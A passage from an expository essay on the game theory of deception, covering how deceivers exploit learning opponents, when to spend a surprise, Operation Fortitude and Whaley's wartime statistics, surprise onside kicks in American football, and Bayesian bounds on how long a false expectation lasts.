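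In the first version, the value of deception ranged from 0 to 72 on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on the starting position. It was higher when player 2 started with the ball. Where the value is close to zero, player 1 would lose little by telling player 2 about the jump. Much of the gain can come from the delay before player 2 notices. In some positions, player 1 gained 47 points more against an opponent who noticed late than against one who noticed immediately.

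Errors about the alarm threshold did little harm. Shi and colleagues tested the plan for a threshold of 2 against thresholds from 1 to 12. In the worst cases, the plan lost about 2 to 4 points from a payoff of more than 92.

They did not test a more basic error, in which player 1 wrongly believes that player 2 does not know about the jump. Player 1 would then delay a good move to hide something player 2 already knows, while player 2 avoids the step that player 1 is waiting for.

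## Building a false expectation over repeated play

A deceiver can create a false expectation instead of waiting for an opponent who already has one. The senders in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment did this by telling the truth four times. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to a game for money and then plays well. They study this kind of deception in games that the same two players repeat for a known number of rounds.

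### An observer who counts

The observer in this model chooses its moves using only a count of the deceiver's past moves, ignoring their order. In the main version, it plays whichever move would have earned the highest total against everything the deceiver has done so far. Game theorists call this rule fictitious play or follow-the-leader. The rule is sensible if the deceiver draws every move at random from one fixed probability distribution, and the observer wrongly acts as if that were true.

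For a game of $T$ rounds, the deception bonus is

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t,b_t)\;-\;T\,u(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}).$$

Here $u$ is the deceiver's payoff, $a_t$ is the deceiver's move in round $t$, and $b_t$ is the observer's reply to the tally at that point. The best mixed strategy to announce in advance is $\mathbf{a}$, and the observer's best reply to it is $\mathbf{b}$. In a zero-sum game, the announced strategy earns the deceiver's security value, so the bonus is what the best sequence earns above that value.

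One of their examples is matching pennies with an extra column. The table shows the deceiver's gains:

| | Observer plays a | Observer plays b | Observer plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver plays a | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deceiver plays b | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In columns a and b, the observer's gain is the deceiver's loss. Column c gives the observer a tiny payoff, $\varepsilon/T$, so the observer chooses it when a and b have equal expected payoffs. Subtracting that amount from the deceiver's payoff would make the game exactly zero-sum and change the total by at most $\varepsilon$. As in ordinary matching pennies, the best strategy for the deceiver to announce is flipping a fair coin, which has an expected payoff of zero.

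Now let the deceiver alternate, starting with b. The observer breaks ties by taking the leftmost column.

| Round | Observer's scores for a and b | Observer plays | Deceiver plays | Deceiver gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | a | b | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1 | b | a | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | c | b | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1 | b | a | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | c | b | 0 |

From round 2 on, the observer alternates between b and c, and the deceiver wins every other round. The total after ten rounds is 6. The pattern is simple, but the observer can't detect it because it keeps only a tally, and a tally of five a's and five b's is the same in any order.

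No other sequence does better in ten rounds. After the first round, the deceiver can win only by playing whichever move is behind in the tally, and each win narrows the gap by one. Once the gap is gone, the deceiver must use a round to reopen it and gains nothing in that round. In plain matching pennies, without column c, the observer plays a when the tally is level, so the same alternation wins every round.

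### From no bonus to an unlimited one

If the deceiver also has a third move, c, the bonus can be as large as we like. Suppose c earns the deceiver nothing against columns a and b, but a prize of $B$ against column c. The deceiver plays b, then a, which levels the scores and leads the observer to choose column c in round 3. The deceiver then plays c and takes the prize. It wins 1 in each of the other $T - 1$ rounds, for a total of $T - 1 + B$. With ten rounds and a prize of 100, the total is 109.

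A deceiver who announced the strategy could win very little of the prize. The observer would choose column c only if the announced probability of c were at most $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + BT)$, and at that probability the deceiver's expected gain over the whole game is less than $\varepsilon$. The counting observer chooses column c because the deceiver has not yet made the move that makes it dangerous.

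Deception gains nothing if the observer has one move that is best whatever the deceiver does. That move always scores highest, so the observer chooses it regardless of the history of play. In Ahmadi and colleagues' example, the deceiver would earn 10 if the observer switched columns, but the observer never does, so the deceiver earns only 1 per round.

Between these extremes, the deceiver may have to give something up first. Ahmadi and colleagues show this with a game that isn't zero-sum, in which replying as well as possible to the observer's next move earns 1 per round, while wasting every other round earns $B/2$ on average. A zero-sum example is easy to build too. The entries are again the deceiver's gains:

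| | Observer plays left | Observer plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | 1 | 1 |
| Blunder | 0 | −1 |
| Strike | 0 | 10 |

The solid move guarantees the deceiver 1 per round, which is the most the deceiver could get by announcing a strategy. The blunder is worse than the solid move in both columns, so no player thinking only about the current round would make it. But after one blunder, the right-hand column has the higher score, so the observer moves right and the deceiver strikes. Over ten rounds the deceiver earns $0 + 10 + 8 = 18$ instead of 10.

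The trick works only once, because the strike lowers the right-hand column's score by 10. Luring the observer back would take ten more blunders, which would lose more than a second strike would gain.

### Planning the sequence

In a game with two moves and 100 rounds, the deceiver has about $10^{30}$ sequences to choose from. But the observer reacts only to the tally, so the deceiver needs to know only the best way to arrive at each tally, and there are about 5,000 of those. Ahmadi and colleagues fill in a table with the rule

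$$V(c) = \max_{i:\,c_i \ge 1}\Big[V(c - e_i) + u\big(a_i, f(c - e_i)\big)\Big].$$

$V(c)$ is the most the deceiver can have earned by the time the tally is $c$. The tally $c - e_i$ has one fewer play of move $i$ than $c$, and $f$ gives the observer's reply to a tally. In matching pennies with the extra column, playing a first earns −1 and playing b first earns 1. The second move earns 1 in either order, so the most the deceiver can earn by playing each move once is $\max(-1+1,\ 1+1) = 2$. The best plan for the whole game earns the largest $V(c)$ among tallies whose counts add up to $T$.

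This dynamic programming method is exact, but its table grows quickly with the number of moves. With ten moves and 100 rounds, the table has about 47 trillion entries.

In a long game, an observer that remembers only the last few moves is easier to plan against. If the observer remembers only the last move, the deceiver can repeat a cycle in which no move occurs twice. With $k$ moves and payoffs between 0 and $H$, the best such cycle earns at most $(3k+1)H$ less than the best possible sequence, however long the game lasts. Against an observer with unlimited memory, short cycles can fail completely. In one game where the deceiver has five moves, the only prize becomes available when several running totals return to zero at the same time. The moves change those totals in steps of 11, 13, 17 and 19, so the deceiver needs 12,901 rounds to collect the prize.

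For large games, there is probably no efficient planning method. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that planning against the counting observer is NP-hard even in zero-sum games, so a fast method would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one. It is just as hard to find a plan guaranteed to earn a given fraction of the best payoff, or one that comes within $T^\alpha$ points of it for any fixed $\alpha$ below 1.

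The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle has some true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which names three settings and requires at least one of them. The deceiver's moves set variables to true or false, and one last move, Done, wins an enormous prize if the observer plays its own Done column in the same round. With three variables, each setting move changes the observer's scores like this:

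| Observer's column | Change in score |
|---|---|
| one for each variable | 0 if the move sets that variable, −2 otherwise |
| one for each clause | −4 if the move satisfies that clause, 0 otherwise |
| Done | −1 |

After three moves, Done scores −3. If the deceiver has set a variable twice, that variable's column scores at least −2. If a clause is still unsatisfied, its column scores 0. In both cases the observer prefers that column to Done. Otherwise every other column scores −4 or less, and the observer plays Done. The deceiver therefore wins the prize only by solving the puzzle.

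A deceiver can quickly work out a best reply to the observer's next move. The theorem therefore implies that a deceiver who does only that must sometimes earn far less than the best plan would, unless all those hard problems can also be solved quickly. But the theorem describes the worst case, and its games have many moves and an enormous prize. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether planning is still hard in zero-sum games whose payoffs are whole numbers that stay small compared with the number of rounds.

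### What the bonus looks like in random games

Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in games with random payoffs between −1 and 1, running 500 trials for each setting. The average bonus was consistently low in general-sum games, where the players' interests are not strictly opposed. It was much larger in zero-sum games, where it also increased with the number of moves. In both kinds of game, the bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the counting observer did not become harder to exploit with experience.

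They suggest that random general-sum games often contain outcomes that suit both players, which leaves less to gain from deception. For zero-sum games, their explanation is that with more moves, the deceiver is more likely to have a very good reply to whatever the observer does next.

Much of the measured bonus may come from facing a predictable opponent, which has little to do with false expectations. Before the first round there is no history, so the deceiver cannot have misled the observer, but it already knows which column the observer will pick. If both players have $n$ moves, the best reply to that column earns $(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average, which is 0.5 for three moves and 0.82 for ten. The average value of such a game is zero. The experiment doesn't separate this gain from the gain from shaping what the observer expects.

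### An observer who can't lose much

When the deceiver alternates moves in plain matching pennies, the counting observer loses every round, although it would have broken even by playing either move throughout. A player's regret is how much more its best single move, played in every round, would have earned against the same opposing moves than the player actually earned. A learning rule is no-regret if its regret is sure to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does.

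In a zero-sum game, this property is enough to limit any deceiver. Let $y_t$ be the observer's mixture in round $t$, and let $R$ be the most its regret can be after $T$ rounds. The deceiver's gains are the observer's losses, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t,y_t)\ \le\ \min_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t,b) + R.$$

Now let $\bar{x}$ be the mixture that plays each of the deceiver's moves as often as the deceiver actually played it. The sum on the right equals $T\,u(\bar{x},b)$. Since $\bar{x}$ is a mixed strategy like any other, it can't guarantee more than the deceiver's security value $v$, so $\min_b u(\bar{x},b) \le v$. Therefore

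$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t,y_t)\ \le\ Tv + R.$$

The deceiver averages at most $v + R/T$ per round, and $R/T$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The proof doesn't use the observer's beliefs or the order of the deceiver's moves, so the bound holds however the deceiver builds up a false expectation and then exploits it.

The best-known no-regret rule is multiplicative weights. The observer computes the same scores as before, but plays each move with a probability proportional to $e^{\eta \times \text{score}}$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly the rule favours the highest-scoring move. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gives an upper limit on how much a deceiver who knows the rule exactly can gain beyond $Tv$. If the observer has $m$ moves and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the limit is $\ln(m)/\eta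 + \eta T/2$. In matching pennies over 10,000 rounds, the limit is smallest, at about 118 points, when $\eta$ is about 0.012.

Alternation still works against this observer, but it wins only about 59 points over 10,000 rounds, compared with 10,000 against the counting observer. When the tally is level, the observer chooses either column with equal probability, so the deceiver gains nothing on average. When one move is ahead, the observer is slightly more likely to choose the matching column, which gives the deceiver an average gain of $\tanh(\eta) \approx 0.012$.

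Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, show two ways a deceiver can exploit a family of such rules. A deceiver who plays its equilibrium policy can gain while the observer is still trying moves that do badly against it. This gain is proportional to $1/\eta$, because an observer with a small $\eta$ takes longer to drop a bad move. In games like matching pennies, where no move does badly against the equilibrium policy, the deceiver can alternate between two strategies and profit from the observer's delay in following. That gain is proportional to $\eta T$. Changing $\eta$ to reduce one gain increases the other, and the observer's best choice of $\eta$ keeps the total proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. The gain per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as the bound on player 1's advantage in Aumann and Maschler's games.

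Elaborate plans also gain little over a simple policy against a no-regret observer. A deceiver who best-responds to the observer's current mixture earns at least $v$ in every round. No sequence of moves can earn more than $Tv + R$, so this policy is within $R$ of the best one, as Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*. The blunder in the earlier example paid off because the observer put all its weight on the leading column. Against a no-regret observer, all the blunders in a game together can improve on the simple policy by at most $R$.

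This protection depends on the game being zero-sum. Assos and colleagues review general-sum games in which a planner facing certain learners, including multiplicative weights, earns a fixed amount more per round than the best announced strategy would. Stronger learning rules prevent this. A no-swap-regret learner, for example, does nearly as well as if it had replaced every use of any one move with any other. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that the best announced strategy is optimal against such learners.

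The limit also depends on the stakes and the length of the game. If the largest payoff is 100 instead of 1, the limit is 100 times higher. Over 100 rounds of a game in which the observer has two moves, it would then be nearly 1,200 points, which is more than enough to allow one very damaging surprise. The limit also requires that the observer find out after each round how its other moves would have done, or at least how its own move did, though it learns more slowly from its own result alone. The observer in Karabag and colleagues' model gets neither kind of feedback.

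### People against learning programs

People also plan against learners. In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), more than 600 people played 40 rounds against programs that followed simple learning rules. The player and the program were rival firms that each chose how much to produce. Each unit cost 1 to make, and the price fell by 1 for every unit that either firm produced. In equilibrium, each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296. The game isn't zero-sum, since both firms can profit or lose together, but it shows whether people will sacrifice profit now to change what a learner does later. The players knew that they faced a fixed program, but not which one.

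One program gave the best reply to the player's previous output, so it was an observer with a memory of one move. Many players found that if they kept producing about 54 units, the program retreated to about 27, which earned the player 1,458 per round. One went further and repeated a cycle of four outputs, with slight variations. Ignoring the random noise in the program's choices, the cycle worked as follows:

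| Player's output | Program's output | Player's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The player flooded the market at a loss, which drove the program out, and then profited for three rounds while the program gradually returned. This averaged 1,520 per round, compared with 1,522 for the best possible cycle (108, 68, 54, 41). The player wrote "tried to trick him" and "tricked him" in comments about these games.

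Players needed more patience against fictitious play, because the average over a long history changes slowly, but they gradually pushed that program back as well. People who returned for another game earned more than the equilibrium profit on average against both programs, while first-time players earned slightly less.

The one program that players could not exploit copied whichever firm had earned more in the previous round. If a player got ahead by producing a lot, the program did the same in the next round, and both firms' profits collapsed. Players earned less than half as much against it as against the best-reply program, and less than the program itself did.

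People may be less inclined to try this on each other. Players in this experiment produced over 33% more than the equilibrium amount, while those in a similar experiment with human opponents produced about 9% less. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may want to be fair to other people, expect retaliation, or think that humans are harder to fool. For zero-sum games, they cite an experiment by Coricelli in which people exploited a biased version of fictitious play.

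### Misleading a defender who learns from attacks

A defender may use past attacks to work out what the attacker wants, rather than to predict moves. Wildlife rangers, for example, can plan patrols from the traces that poachers leave. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, study an attacker who knows the defender is doing this and sometimes attacks a less attractive target to hide its preferences.

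A small zero-sum game shows the trade-off. A ranger guards one of two areas, north or south, on each of two days. A poacher gains 2 in its favourite area and 1 in the other, but nothing if the area is guarded. The ranger thinks either area could be the favourite, and guards each with probability one half on the first day.

Suppose the favourite is north. An honest poacher goes north on the first day and gains 1 on average. A ranger who assumes the poacher went to its favourite then guards north with probability 2/3, the best defence against a poacher known to prefer it, and the poacher gains 2/3 on the second day. If the poacher starts in the south instead, it gains only 1/2 on the first day. But the ranger, mistaking south for the favourite, then guards north with probability 1/3, and the poacher gains 4/3 by going north on the second day.

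| Ranger | Poacher | Poacher's total |
|---|---|---|
| presumes honesty | honest | 1.67 |
| presumes honesty | lies on the first day | 1.83 |
| allows for lies | lies half the time on the first day | 1.75 |
| ignores the first day | honest | 2.00 |

In the equilibrium, shown in the third row, the first attack gives no information about the poacher's favourite area. The ranger still guards the attacked area with probability 5/8, because otherwise the poacher would score more by being honest than by lying. Even a ranger who believes the lie does better than one who ignores the first attack, because the poacher gives up half a point to lie.

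Nguyen and colleagues computed equilibria for random games with more targets and up to three rounds. Their payoffs are not zero-sum, but an attack on an unguarded target is always good for the attacker and bad for the defender. With two types of attacker, lying was most common when the defender was unsure which type it faced, since a single attack does little to change a confident defender's mind. Attackers also lied more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had nearly enough resources to cover them all.

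They then compared defenders who allow for lies with defenders who assume honesty, in three-round games with five targets. When the defender assumed honesty, lying greatly increased the attacker's payoff and greatly reduced the defender's. Both effects were far smaller when the defender allowed for lies.

In these games, both sides choose at the same time. Nguyen and colleagues also considered a defender who commits to a mixed strategy that the attacker sees before each attack. They proved that with two targets, two types of attacker and one guard, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker never lies if the defender doesn't randomise over which mixed strategy to commit to.

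## When to use a surprise

The senders in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment knew from the start that the fifth period would count most, so they knew when to stop telling the truth. Deceivers rarely know in advance which occasion will matter most. An unexpected move usually works only once, because the opponent then starts to watch for it. A deceiver who uses it on a minor occasion may not have it for a major one, but the opponent may discover the secret if the deceiver waits too long.

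### Waiting for high stakes

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) models when to use a hidden advantage, such as a double agent, a cracked code, a new weapon or a sudden change in a familiar routine. On each occasion, the advantage's owner sees what is at stake and decides whether to use it and risk exposing it. The owner knows how often large stakes come up, but not when they will come up next. In this model, the best rule is to wait until the stakes pass a threshold.

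Axelrod illustrates the trade-off with a dice game. His figures fit a game in which the player either stops and wins twice the roll in dollars or pays the amount of the roll to throw again. On average, stopping at the first roll earns $7, waiting for a 3 or higher earns $8.25, the most of any strategy, and waiting for a 6 loses $3.

The threshold is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the stakes $s$ are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 each day, the advantage is gone once the deceiver uses it, and the discount factor is 0.9 per day. Let $V$ be the value of having the advantage before the day's stakes are known. Using it earns $s$ and waiting is worth $0.9V$, so the threshold is $T = 0.9V$. The deceiver takes whichever is larger:

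$$V = T\cdot T + (1-T)\cdot\frac{1+T}{2} = \frac{1+T^2}{2}.$$

The first term covers the days below the threshold, when the deceiver waits. The second covers the days above it, when the stakes average $(1+T)/2$. Replacing $V$ with $T/0.9$ gives

$$0.9T^2 - 2T + 0.9 = 0, \qquad T = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-0.9^2}}{0.9} \approx 0.63.$$

The deceiver therefore lets more than six days in ten pass without using the advantage. The advantage is worth 0.70 under this rule, compared with 0.5 if the deceiver uses it on the first day.

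Secrets can also leak before use, or survive it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, call the chance that an unused resource will still work next time its persistence, $P$, and the chance that it will still work after use its stealth, $S$. Using it is now worth $s + 0.9SV$ and waiting is worth $0.9PV$. The same steps as before give

$$T = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-k^2}}{k}, \qquad k = \frac{0.9(P-S)}{1-0.9S}.$$

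| Chance the secret lasts if unused | Chance it lasts if used | Threshold | Value of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.52 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.36 | 2.02 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 1.79 |

The threshold falls when the secret is likely to leak even if unused, because saving it is then less valuable. It also falls when the secret is likely to survive use, because the deceiver risks less by using it. In the last row, using the advantage doesn't make its loss any more likely, so the deceiver should use it every day.

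The possibility of rare but enormous stakes raises the threshold for using a surprise. Suppose a die roll sets the stakes, the secret never leaks and one use destroys it. If the stakes equal the roll, the deceiver should wait for a 5 or a 6. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, the deceiver should wait for the 32.

Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too soon in 2010 when it abruptly stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics and car makers need. China did this after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler following a collision near disputed islands. China controlled 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not apply the same pressure again. Its advantage would probably have lasted for years if it had not used it. By contrast, the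 makers of the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, had good reason to use it early. The worm relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have found and fixed.

According to a commentary on a University of Kent blog, a weakness of the model is that users have to guess the probabilities and put numbers on effects nobody can measure. That is a good reason to distrust any exact threshold, though the directions in the table don't depend on exact figures.

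The model also leaves out the opponent's response. Axelrod assumes that the stakes don't depend on the deceiver's choice, but an observer who knows that surprises come on important days can be more careful on those days. Suppose this extra vigilance halves the deceiver's expected gain whenever the stakes exceed 0.8. In the simplest case, the deceiver would do best to use the surprise when the stakes are between about 0.48 and 0.8, and to hold it back on most days with higher stakes.

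### Why a quiet past proves little

On days below the threshold nothing happens, whether or not the opponent has a secret. Suppose an observer puts the chance of a hidden advantage at 30%, and then sees ten quiet days with stakes below 0.6. A deceiver with a threshold of 0.63 would have stayed quiet on all of them, so the chance is still 30%. An observer who thinks the deceiver would use an advantage half the time, regardless of the stakes, gets a very different answer:

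$$\frac{0.3\times(1/2)^{10}}{0.3\times(1/2)^{10}+0.7} \approx 0.0004.$$

This observer feels almost completely safe when an important day arrives. Ettinger and Jehiel's coarse receivers made a similar mistake by taking four true messages as evidence that the fifth would be true.

Silence on an important day is much better evidence that the deceiver has no advantage. In this model, a single silent day with stakes above 0.63 would show it. Past silence is therefore weak evidence mainly when important days are rare, as Axelrod and Iliev think they are in international affairs. They warn against judging one's vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate. Axelrod suggests that leaders may be most overconfident in their ability to predict opponents when the stakes become large.

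A deceiver can also create a quiet routine on purpose. *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, from a US Army manual on battlefield deception, describes how three German warships escaped from the French port of Brest in February 1942. The Germans had jammed British radar at the same time every day until the operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere. On the day of the escape, the operators again dismissed the jamming as noise, like the observer who mistook a run of correct readings for sensor errors.

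The British did something similar in 1943. Small groups of Mosquito bombers repeatedly flew the same route to Berlin. On the night of the raid on the weapons site at Peenemünde, eight Mosquitoes took that route again and drew 203 German fighters to Berlin. The British lost 40 of the 597 bombers they sent to Peenemünde. A postwar German account claimed that the fighters could otherwise have shot down another 160.

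### Operation Fortitude

The stakes were exceptionally high in June 1944, when the Allies invaded German-occupied France. Operation Fortitude, which Crawford's game of Calais and Normandy models, was their plan to mislead the Germans about where the main attack would come. The Pas-de-Calais was the natural landing site because it offered the shortest Channel crossing, better air cover from England and a shorter road to Germany. Hitler and almost all his senior advisers expected the invasion there. The Allies knew this from Ultra, their programme for reading coded German messages, and chose to land in Normandy.

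Fortitude had two parts. In the north, a fictitious British army in Scotland threatened Norway. In the south, the First United States Army Group, under General George Patton, was supposedly preparing to cross from south-east England to Calais. The army group was mostly invented. Radio operators sent messages between units that did not exist, workers built dummy landing craft, and double agents reported troops that were not there.

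The deception continued after the landings on 6 June. The Allies could no longer hide the attack on Normandy, so they presented it as a feint to draw German forces away from Calais. On 9 June Juan Pujol, a double agent whom the British called Garbo, sent the Germans a report saying so. Nineteen German divisions were still at Calais after D-Day, waiting for Patton. *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969), a study of surprise in modern war, counts 59 German divisions on the western front on the day of the landings, so almost a third of the force was in the wrong place.

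This was the same kind of blindness as in Karabag and colleagues' line defence, but the Germans had much better evidence. They could see the Allied army in Normandy but misread what it meant because they were still sure that the main attack would come at Calais.

Fortitude fits Axelrod's advice on timing. The British had controlled German spies for years and kept them credible with true reports, then used that credibility when it mattered most. The lie did not expose Pujol, and the Germans awarded him the Iron Cross. According to the US Army manual, people often go on trusting a double agent despite strong evidence against him, and fears of losing an advantage by using it are often exaggerated. The British long hesitated to drop the metal strips that confuse radar, partly because they had no defence if the Germans copied the idea, but the strips remained useful well after their first use.

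It is harder to say how much of the German mistake the Allies caused. Whaley counts 18 German divisions in Norway and Denmark on D-Day. The Allies learned from Ultra that no large force was leaving Norway and concluded that the northern deception had worked. According to the manual, they were wrong, because Hitler was keeping troops there for his own reasons. The Germans also expected a landing at Calais before Fortitude began, and would surely have kept some divisions there without it. The case that Fortitude had an effect is stronger for the weeks after D-Day, when the Germans had an obvious reason to move.

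### Using what the opponent already believes

The manual draws from such cases Magruder's principle, that it is easier to make opponents keep a belief than to change it. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a defender gives Calais a probability of 80%, and evidence then leaks that is three times as likely if the target is Normandy. The odds on Calais fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, so the defender still favours Calais and the deceiver need do nothing. If the defender had started with 80% on Normandy, the same leak would have left odds of 12 to 1 against Calais. To bring the odds to 4 to 3 in favour of Calais, the deceiver would have to plant evidence that seems 16 times as likely if Calais is the target.

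Planners have mostly followed the principle. In the manual's historical data, 110 of 131 deceptions (84%) built on what the enemy already believed. This count doesn't show that the approach worked, but according to the manual, these deceptions were also more likely to achieve surprise.

The best-known figures on surprise come from Whaley's study of 68 wars, campaigns and major battles between 1914 and 1968 that opened with strategic surprise, strategic deception or both. Surprise occurred in 61 of them and deception in 57. In every case the victim had some warning, more or less specific, so surprise depended on how the victim interpreted the warnings.

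False alarms made warnings harder to interpret. In a larger set of 163 operations, the attacker achieved surprise in 17 of the 20 that followed false alarms (85%), compared with 85 of the other 143 (59%). In at least five of those 17, some of the warnings had been correct when given, but the attacker then postponed the operation, so the informants lost credibility just before they gave the right date.

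Whaley also compared casualties, leaving out the most extreme cases:

| Type of operation | Number of cases | Defender's casualties for each one of the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| surprise and deception | 59 | 6.3 |
| surprise without deception | 20 | 2.0 |
| deception without surprise | 5 | 1.3 |
| neither | 40 | 1.1 |

The gap between the first two rows suggests that deception makes surprise more damaging. But commanders who plan deceptions may also be better at planning everything else, and we can't tell from the table how much of the gap is due to each.

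### Missing failures

The more serious problem is how cases got into the study. Deceptions that led to famous victories are recorded in memoirs and official histories, while those the enemy never noticed may have left no record. Whaley's search probably made this worse. In the introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley describes adopting a rule of thumb about halfway through the research, which was to look closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. This would make the two seem more closely connected than they are. Whaley also acknowledges that operations with neither are badly under-represented.

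Missing records of failed deceptions could greatly inflate the apparent success rate. Among the 67 strategic cases that Whaley tabulated, 56 involved deception and 49 of those achieved surprise, a success rate of 87.5%. If historians recorded every success but only one failure in seven, a true success rate of 50% would produce the same figure.

The record does include some failed deceptions. In 1941 the Germans pretended to prepare an invasion of England to hide their coming attack on Russia. According to the manual, the cover story called for a force that included eight infantry divisions, but the planners had only five landing barges and ten fishing boats to carry it.

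A random sample avoids part of the problem. *Military Deception in Focus*, in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, sampled 40 historical battles at random and found deception in 30% to 53% of operations, whereas earlier estimates had exceeded 80%. This corrects the estimate of how common deception is, but not the estimate of how often it works.

### Onside kicks

American football provides many more trials, and its statisticians record failures as well as successes. After scoring, a team kicks the ball to its opponents, usually far down the field. In an onside kick, it kicks the ball just over ten yards and tries to recover it first. Late in a game, when a losing team badly needs the ball, the receiving team expects an onside kick and sends on players who are good at catching. Earlier, it is usually less prepared.

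Kicking teams recovered about 60% of surprise onside kicks. The NFL's *What Can Player Tracking Data Tell Us About the Onside Kick?* (2019) gives a historical average of 12% for expected onside kicks, and Bruin Sports Analytics, a student group, finds about 11%.

Whether 60% is good enough depends on what the kicking team risks. Analysts measure this in expected points, the average number of points that a position is worth to a team. A football analysis reposted in the forum thread *4th and 1 at your own 39* values an ordinary kickoff at −0.7 points for the kicking team, a recovered onside kick at +1.2 and a failed one at −2.1. The break-even recovery rate $x$ is then

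$$1.2x - 2.1(1-x) = -0.7, \qquad x \approx 42\%.$$

At a 60% success rate, a surprise onside kick is worth −0.12 points, 0.58 more than an ordinary kickoff. The advantage looks bigger in Harvard Sports Analysis' *The Payout of Surprise Onside Kicks Has Never Been Higher* (2016), which values a surprise attempt at +0.44 points. The same group's *Evaluating The Surprise Onside Kick* (2014) puts an ordinary kickoff at −0.51.

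These figures imply that teams should have tried it more often. More attempts would have made receivers warier and lowered the recovery rate, but another attempt was worthwhile as long as the rate stayed above 42%.

A small game gives a rough idea of how often to try a surprise onside kick. Suppose receivers can either drop back early, which gives the kicking team a 60% chance of recovery, or stay alert, which cuts it to 12%, and the kicking team can't tell which they chose. In equilibrium, receivers stay alert 37% of the time, which lowers the recovery rate to 42%. Staying alert saves them about 1.6 points against an onside kick. If it loses them 0.1 points against an ordinary kickoff, which is a guess, the kicking team should try an onside kick about 6% of the time. The NFL reported only one surprise attempt in the first four weeks of the 2019 season, when teams kicked off hundreds of times.

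The 60% recovery rate for surprise onside kicks probably exaggerates what extra attempts would have achieved, since coaches may have chosen moments when they noticed receivers leaving early. Onside kicks became harder to recover after the NFL changed its rules in 2018, and the recovery rate for expected ones fell to 6.1%, so the 2019 results are not a fair test of the earlier figures.

Under Axelrod's model, a team has little reason to save a surprise onside kick for later in an ordinary game, because one early kickoff matters about as much as another. Axelrod and Iliev advise using a resource as soon as possible and for as long as possible when the stakes are constant. A team has more reason to save the surprise for a championship, where the stakes are higher. In the Super Bowl of February 2010, the New Orleans Saints opened the second half with an onside kick, the first in any Super Bowl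 before the fourth quarter. Tsodikov notes in a student project that the Indianapolis Colts did not have their catching specialists on the field. The Saints recovered the ball, scored a touchdown and went on to win.

In 2024 the NFL allowed onside kicks only for a losing team in the fourth quarter and required the team to announce the attempt. doc.surf's *onside kick* points out that these rules removed the surprise.

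## How evidence and caution limit the deceiver

A surprise onside kick stops working once the receivers expect it. Other observers can also learn to expect a deceiver's move, if they see it and had considered it possible. How long a false expectation lasts depends on how much weight the observer first gave the truth and how much its observations reveal.

### A limit on prediction errors

Suppose the observer keeps a list of policies the deceiver might be following. It gives each one a starting weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and predicts the next observation by averaging over the list. Relative entropy measures how wrong a prediction is. If an observation $o$ has true probability $P(o)$ and the observer gives it probability $M(o)$, the error is

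$$D = \sum_o P(o)\,\ln\frac{P(o)}{M(o)}.$$

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the observer expects 50%, the error is 0.02 per toss. If an event is certain to happen and the observer gives it a 60% chance, the error is 0.5.

Let $w$ be the starting weight of the deceiver's true policy. The observer's probability for a whole sequence of observations $h$ is a weighted average over the list, and the true policy alone contributes $w\,P(h)$ to it. So $M(h) \ge w\,P(h)$, and the logarithm of $P(h)/M(h)$ is at most $\ln(1/w)$. That logarithm is a sum with one term for each step, so taking averages gives

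$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_t\right] \le \ln\frac1w,$$

however long the game lasts. With $w = 0.01$, the total is at most 4.6 units. On average, the observer can make an error of 0.5 at no more than about 9 steps, or an error of 0.02 at no more than about 230. Small deviations can therefore last much longer than large ones.

In a version of the fork example without the sensor, the guard learns each morning which road the attacker took. The attacker always goes right, but the guard assigns that a 1% probability and assigns 99% to an attacker who goes left nine times in ten.

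| Night | Guard's probability for "right" | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The attacker gets past the guard on the first two nights and loses from the third night on. The errors add up to almost exactly 4.6.

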